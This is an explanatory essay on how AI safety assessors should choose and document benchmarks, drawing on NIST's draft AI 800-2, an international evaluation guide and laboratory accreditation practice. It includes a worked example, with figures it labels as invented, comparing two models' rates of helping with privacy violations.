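The assessor in the privacy case may have no reason to prefer A or B, but the company can't see that from the scores. It can check the choice of benchmark only if the assessor writes down the other candidates and the reasons for rejecting them. Official guidance now covers much of what this record should contain, though mainly for tests of ability.

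### NIST's draft guidance

NIST released the first public draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, on 30 January 2026. The guidance is mainly for technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators. It covers three stages of evaluation: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

In the practices discussed in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), evaluators define their objectives (Practice 1.1) and then select benchmarks to meet them (Practice 1.2). This order discourages the common shortcut of running a familiar benchmark and then looking for a claim that the score supports. When reporting results, evaluators should consider publishing scores for individual test items as well as totals (Practice 3.2), and they should qualify their claims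 (Practice 3.3).

AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. The comment period closed on 31 March, and in July other institutes were still citing the January version. NIST has since moved on to other subjects. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a separate draft until 22 February.

### The international network's selection criteria

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its guide in July 2026 and built it on NIST's draft. It tells evaluators to survey the public benchmarks first, and then to check each candidate on five points:

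- What the benchmark claims to measure, and whether its construction and earlier use support that claim. Evaluators should read test items where they can.
- Whether it "directly measures the construct of interest", is only related to it, or predicts some later outcome.
- Whether its difficulty suits the purpose, since tests that are "too easy or too hard" don't help to compare models.
- Its quality, including the number and variety of items and the risk of contamination.
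- Practical matters such as cost, and whether other people have published results on it.

These five criteria are good for choosing a benchmark, but they aren't enough to justify the choice. An evaluator could follow all of them without explaining why they rejected the other candidates, or whether one of those would have reversed the result.

The guide excludes tests of refusals and of how models tend to behave, so strictly it doesn't cover the privacy case. Most of its advice still applies, except the advice on elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until a model shows what it can do. An evaluator measuring ability may reword prompts so that the model refuses less often. In a privacy test, refusals are part of the result, and rewording prompts to eliminate them would measure how easily someone can bypass them.

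For elicitation, the network suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the reported result. On a benchmark with 100 prompts, that leaves at most 30 for the result, and an unsafe rate of 30% would then have a standard error of 8.4 percentage points. An assessor with nothing to tune can keep almost all the prompts for the final run.

### Comments from Princeton and from civil rights groups

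The Princeton researchers want NIST to make reliability a separate objective. Their definition is broader than the one in classical test theory. It covers whether a system behaves the same way each time, handles changes in wording, can predict when it is likely to fail, and fails without doing serious damage. In more than 500 runs across 14 models, they found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability barely improved. They call the findings preliminary, and they developed the framework they recommend.

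Their most useful suggestion for the privacy case is to run each task several times, because a single run can't distinguish a model that always helps with the same requests from one that sometimes helps with any of them. Suppose a model helps with 20% of privacy requests when the assessor sends each one once. If it always helps with the same fifth of the requests, someone who sends every request five times still gets help with 20% of them. If it has a 20% chance of helping each time it receives any request, the same person gets help with $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%, of them.

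The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 18 organisations signed, concentrates on the first stage. The alliance had tested whether language models steer home buyers by race, and concluded that evaluators make their highest-stakes decisions when they define what to measure. It wants evaluators to document whether a benchmark can detect unequal treatment of protected groups. For example, a model might help to locate a private person in 22% of cases overall, but in 12% when the target is a man and 32% when the target is a woman. A benchmark can't reveal this difference if its prompts never specify the target's sex, however many prompts it has.

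The alliance also ran into two practical problems. A developer can withdraw the judge model, which breaks the evaluation, so evaluators need a plan for replacing it. Automated scoring also missed faults in the prompt templates that people found by reading the raw data.

NIST has apparently not replied publicly to either comment. It said in advance that it didn't plan to publish the feedback, so outsiders will probably have to compare the final version with the draft to see what NIST accepted. Some of the civil rights groups' requests don't fit the document well, because they want NIST to "require" things in voluntary guidance.

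### How accredited laboratories choose a method

Laboratories that test steel, blood or drinking water have had to justify their methods for decades. Most accredited ones work under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. If the customer hasn't specified a method, the laboratory chooses an appropriate one and tells the customer which. The standard recommends published methods, such as those from standards bodies, reputable technical organisations or scientific journals, but permits a laboratory to develop its own.

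A laboratory that uses a standard method must verify that its own staff and equipment can achieve the required performance. If it invents a method, modifies one or uses one outside its intended scope, it must validate the method, which means showing that it suits the intended use. The laboratory records the procedure, the requirements, the results and a statement that the method is fit for that use. Any departure from a method needs documentation, a technical justification, authorisation and the customer's acceptance.

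The distinction between verifying a method and validating it would be useful for benchmarks. An assessor who reproduces a developer's published score has verified the set-up. An assessor who takes only the privacy prompts from a general safety benchmark, or replaces its judge model, has changed the method and ought to validate it again. Laboratories often validate a method by measuring a reference material with a known value or by comparing results with another laboratory. Nothing like a reference material exists for harmfulness, and the nearest substitute is a set of replies labelled by hand.

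Accreditation bodies have so far shown more interest in laboratories that use AI than in those that test it. *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* (2026), from Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, introduces two bulletins for organisations adopting AI in their own work, and neither adds requirements. *Building Trust in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, from UKAS's Australian counterpart, NATA, proposes accreditation as a way to verify the competence of organisations that assess AI. But it highlights ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, which doesn't establish whether a particular test is valid. Some laboratory may well be accredited for a narrow AI test, but a company can't yet expect accreditation from the firm that runs its safety benchmarks.

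### A record with nine entries

The guidance and the laboratory standard together suggest most of a usable record. Adding the reasons for rejection and a second benchmark gives nine entries, which the assessor should write in this order:

1. The claim
2. The candidates considered
3. The reason for rejecting each unused candidate
4. The evidence of validity
5. The discriminating power for these systems
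6. The full configuration of the scorer
7. The plan, fixed before the results
8. The results under at least one alternative
9. The limits on the conclusion

In the worked example that follows, the benchmarks, scores and costs are all invented.

The company has asked which model is less likely to help with privacy violations. The assessor turns this into a testable claim that model B gives usable steps less often than model A when someone asks, in a single English message, how to get a private person's address or account details without consent.

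The assessor also asks what the company will do with the answer. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from the French AI institute to start with the decision and the results that would change it. Here the company says B costs more, and that it would pay the difference if B's unsafe rate were at least 5 percentage points lower.

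### Candidates and reasons

The assessor finds five candidates:

| Candidate | Privacy prompts | Content | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretext | 900 | Mostly tricking a company into giving out a customer's details | Use |
| Tracing | 600 | Mostly finding a former partner or relative who has moved away | Use as the alternative |
| Leakage | 500 | Whether an agent reveals files it is working on | Reject: concerns a different claim |
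| Short | 40 | A mixture of privacy requests | Reject: could reliably detect only a gap of about 18 points |
| Easy | 700 | Direct requests for home addresses | Reject: ten other recent models all scored below 2% unsafe |

Each reason for rejection is a fact that someone else can check. "Less suitable for our purposes" would be true of any benchmark the assessor didn't want to use. The reason for rejecting Easy also relies on other models' published scores rather than A's and B's, so the assessor can't be using it to remove a benchmark that favours the wrong model.

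Tracing is a good alternative because different people wrote its prompts and its scorer uses a different judge model.

### Validity and discriminating power

The assessor reads 50 random prompts from each of the two chosen benchmarks. All of them fit the definition in the claim, so prompts that don't fit probably make up less than 6% of either benchmark. Both benchmarks measure directly whether a model complies, but they measure harm only indirectly, because a caller who follows the model's script may still fail to get the details.

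The record should also list what evidence is missing. Nobody has compared either benchmark with real incidents. Neither benchmark varies the target's sex or ethnicity, so they can't detect the unequal treatment that the civil rights groups worry about. Privacy benchmarks have also agreed poorly with each other in the past, so the assessor can't assume that results on Pretext hold for privacy in general.

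For discriminating power, the assessor has a small pilot to go on. On 100 Pretext prompts, A complied with 30% and B with 22%, and the two models behaved differently on 20 of the prompts. Let $d$ be the share of prompts on which the models differ and $\delta$ the smallest gap that matters. For an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, the number of prompts needed is roughly

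$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8}{\delta}\right)^2 (d - \delta^2)$$

With $d = 0.20$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the assessor needs about 620 prompts. Pretext has 800 left after the pilot, which is enough. Tracing has 600, which is slightly too few, and the assessor is guessing that A and B also differ on a fifth of Tracing's prompts.

### The scorer's configuration

Another assessor should be able to rescore the same replies from this entry alone. For Pretext it reads:

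| Setting | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Judge model | One named version, from a developer that makes neither A nor B |
| Judge's instructions | Full text attached |
| Scale and threshold | 1 to 5 for how usable the steps are, with 4 and above counting as unsafe |
| Unreadable verdicts | One more attempt, then a person decides |
| Replies from A and B | One per prompt, at the default temperature, with the company's own system instructions |
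| Access | Exact model versions, the provider serving each one, and the dates |
| Code | Identifier of the version used |

Tracing's scorer gives a yes or no depending on whether the reply contains a specific method that would work. Tracing's entry has the same rows.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to validate a judge model against people's labels on a representative sample. The assessor does this with the 200 replies from the pilot. Two people label them without knowing which model wrote which reply, and settle their disagreements. The judge had marked 52 replies as unsafe. The people label nine of those as safe, and label as unsafe seven replies that the judge had marked as safe. They agree with the judge on the other 184 replies, or 92%, and Cohen's kappa is 0.79.

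When comparing models, it matters even more whether the errors favour one of them. Model A accounts for five of the nine false alarms and four of the seven misses. The corrected unsafe rates are 29% for A and 21% for B, so the gap is still 8 points. The assessor checks Tracing's scorer against the same labels.

If the developer withdraws the judge, the assessor can also run a replacement on the same 200 labelled replies and see whether it makes similar errors.

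### Fixing the plan

The network describes preregistration as best practice and defines it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments, and even drafting reports of the results, before setting up the model under test. But the term appears only in the guide's glossary, and the main instructions only tell evaluators to specify in advance what they are evaluating for.

By the glossary's standard, the assessor in the privacy case is already late, because the pilot showed B ahead on Pretext. The record has to disclose this. The final run leaves out the 100 pilot prompts, and the plan gives Tracing, which the assessor hasn't yet run on either model, the power to overturn the result:

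1. Run A and B on the 800 remaining Pretext prompts and all 600 Tracing prompts, and score every reply with both scorers.
2. Report that B is less likely to help only if the 95% interval for the gap favours B on each benchmark under its own scorer, and B also leads when the scorers are swapped.
3. If the benchmarks significantly favour different models, withdraw the general claim and report the two results separately.
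4. Otherwise, call the general comparison inconclusive.
5. List every run, including abandoned ones.

The assessor sends the plan to the company before the final run, so that someone else has a dated copy.

Requiring B to be significantly ahead on both benchmarks protects well against a lucky result. If A and B were equal on both and the errors were independent, this would happen only about 0.06% of the time. But the rule also makes a true difference harder to confirm. If B is 5 points better on each, the chance of detecting the difference is about 89% on Pretext and 79% on Tracing, but only 70% on both.

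### When the claim survives

Suppose the final run gives these results, with the gap in percentage points:

| Prompts | Scorer | A unsafe | B unsafe | Gap | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretext | Pretext | 29% | 21% | 8 | 4.9 to 11.1 |
| Pretext | Tracing | 19% | 14% | 5 | 2.2 to 7.8 |
| Tracing | Pretext | 26% | 19% | 7 | 3.6 to 10.4 |
| Tracing | Tracing | 18% | 12% | 6 | 2.8 to 9.2 |

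The intervals use the paired calculation. For instance, on the Pretext prompts with their own scorer, A alone was unsafe on 112 prompts and B alone on 48.

B leads in all four rows, so the claim holds on every benchmark. But the unsafe rates vary with the benchmark. A's ranges from 18% to 29%, so the assessor shouldn't quote any one of these figures as how often A helps with privacy violations.

The company also wanted to know whether the gap was at least 5 points. The assessor can't promise that, because the gap on Tracing under its own scorer could be as small as 2.8 points. The company can be confident that B is better for requests like these, but it will have to decide whether a gap that may be about 3 points justifies the higher price.

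### When the assessor must narrow or withdraw it

Now suppose the Pretext prompts give the same results as before, but the Tracing prompts favour A:

| Prompts | Scorer | A unsafe | B unsafe | Gap | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracing | Pretext | 20% | 26% | −6 | −9.5 to −2.5 |
| Tracing | Tracing | 12% | 17% | −5 | −8.1 to −1.9 |

Swapping the scorers doesn't change which model leads, but changing the prompts does. Under the plan, the assessor replaces the general claim with two narrower ones: B complied less often than A with Pretext's requests, which are mostly about tricking companies, and more often with Tracing's, which are mostly about finding former partners and relatives. A bank might still choose B, but a housing charity whose clients include people hiding from violent partners would have good reason to choose A.

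If the assessor had pooled all 1,400 prompts, scoring each with its own benchmark's scorer, the average would have hidden the problem. A's unsafe rate would have been 21.7% and B's 19.3%. That gap of 2.4 points is 2.2 standard errors, so B would have had a statistically significant lead, largely because Pretext has more prompts.

The kind of request is the obvious explanation for the reversal, and it is more credible because the assessor described the difference in content before seeing the results. But the benchmarks may also differ in tone or length. A direct test would change only the relationship in each request, from a stranger to a former partner, and check whether the order of A and B changes. The six checks that Li and colleagues propose for edited questions would be useful for this test.

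Under the plan, the general comparison would also have been inconclusive if Tracing had shown B ahead by 1 point, with an interval from −2 to 4, even though that result wouldn't have contradicted Pretext. The assessor could then report B's lead, naming Pretext as the benchmark, and say that a second benchmark didn't confirm it.

### Limits on the conclusion

Even if B wins everywhere, the conclusion covers only single-message English requests, with one attempt each and no jailbreaks. It doesn't establish that B is safe to deploy.

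Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions change. The conclusion here would lapse if either developer updated its model or the company rewrote its system instructions. Changing the judge model wouldn't invalidate the old result, but the assessor would have to check the new judge before comparing new scores with the old ones.

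Some of the record may be too sensitive to publish. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the Canadian government's website, says the aim is to give readers enough information "for results to be understood, trusted, and used responsibly". UK AISI summarises the Canadian institute's position as openness about purpose and methods, except for details that would help attackers or contaminate the test. The assessor could therefore give the company the whole record and publish a version without the prompts and replies, which would still include the rejected candidates, the plan and all the results.

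### The record as a formality

Organisations may learn to fill in the nine entries without thinking. Corporate Compliance Insights described this happening with risk assessments, where an organisation becomes very good at proving that it completed an assessment but less good at showing that it assessed the right risk. Brundage and colleagues worry that AI audits could also become a "checkbox exercise". Clinical trials offer some support for the objection, because researchers have registered them in advance for many years and still sometimes change the outcome they report.

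NIST's newer framework for tailored AI assessments, AI 200-2, may help somewhat. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a method for organisations to build an evaluation from their own objectives instead of using a one-size-fits-all test. Copying last year's answers is harder if the first task is to say what this year's decision is, although organisations can turn a statement of objectives into boilerplate too.

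A better protection is to record checks that could have failed. Any assessor could write "The benchmark is widely used and appropriate" about any popular benchmark. "All 50 sampled prompts fit the definition" is the result of a check that could have found only 35 that fit, and the plan in the privacy case could have forced the assessor to withdraw the claim. To judge whether a record is a formality, a reader can look for an entry that would have changed the conclusion if its result had been different.

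Someone also has to read the records. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Without such a body, the client can choose 20 replies at random and compare them with the scorer's verdicts. Neither check would catch an assessor who ran the tests first and wrote the plan afterwards. But that assessor would be lying in a signed document, which is riskier than leaving out an inconvenient benchmark.

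### The cost for small assessors

Full accreditation takes a lot of work. IntuitionLabs' *ISO/IEC 17025* mentions documentation, validated methods and ongoing audits, and notes that laboratories often have trouble estimating their measurement uncertainty. The record in the privacy case requires much less work.

It mainly takes people's time. Reading 100 prompts takes about two hours. If two people each label 200 replies at a minute per reply, that takes nearly seven hours in total, and writing everything up might take another day. The final run needs 2,800 replies from A and B. At 500 tokens per reply and an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, these would cost $21, and the judges' 5,600 verdicts would add to that. Altogether this is perhaps three days' work, which is very little when choosing a system for a contract worth millions, though a lot for a small job.

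An assessor who can't spare three days can use fewer prompts and make a weaker claim. With 100 prompts per benchmark, the assessor could reliably detect only gaps of about 12 points or more on each, and so probably couldn't tell two similar models apart. That may be enough for a company that would choose the cheaper model anyway.

The network says that which practices assessors with few resources should put first is still an open question. The list of candidates and the plan seem the best places to start, because they take an hour or two and make it much harder to choose a benchmark because of the result it gives. Checking the judge by hand takes more work, but an assessor can reduce it by labelling only the replies on which two judges disagree. This would miss errors that both judges make, and the assessor should note that in the record.

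According to UK AISI, the French institute advises starting with lightweight tests and going deeper only if a signal appears. This saves money, but it can bias the result if the assessor stops whenever the small test favours the expected winner. The plan should therefore specify the size of the small test, the result that would justify a larger one, and a fresh set of prompts for the larger test.
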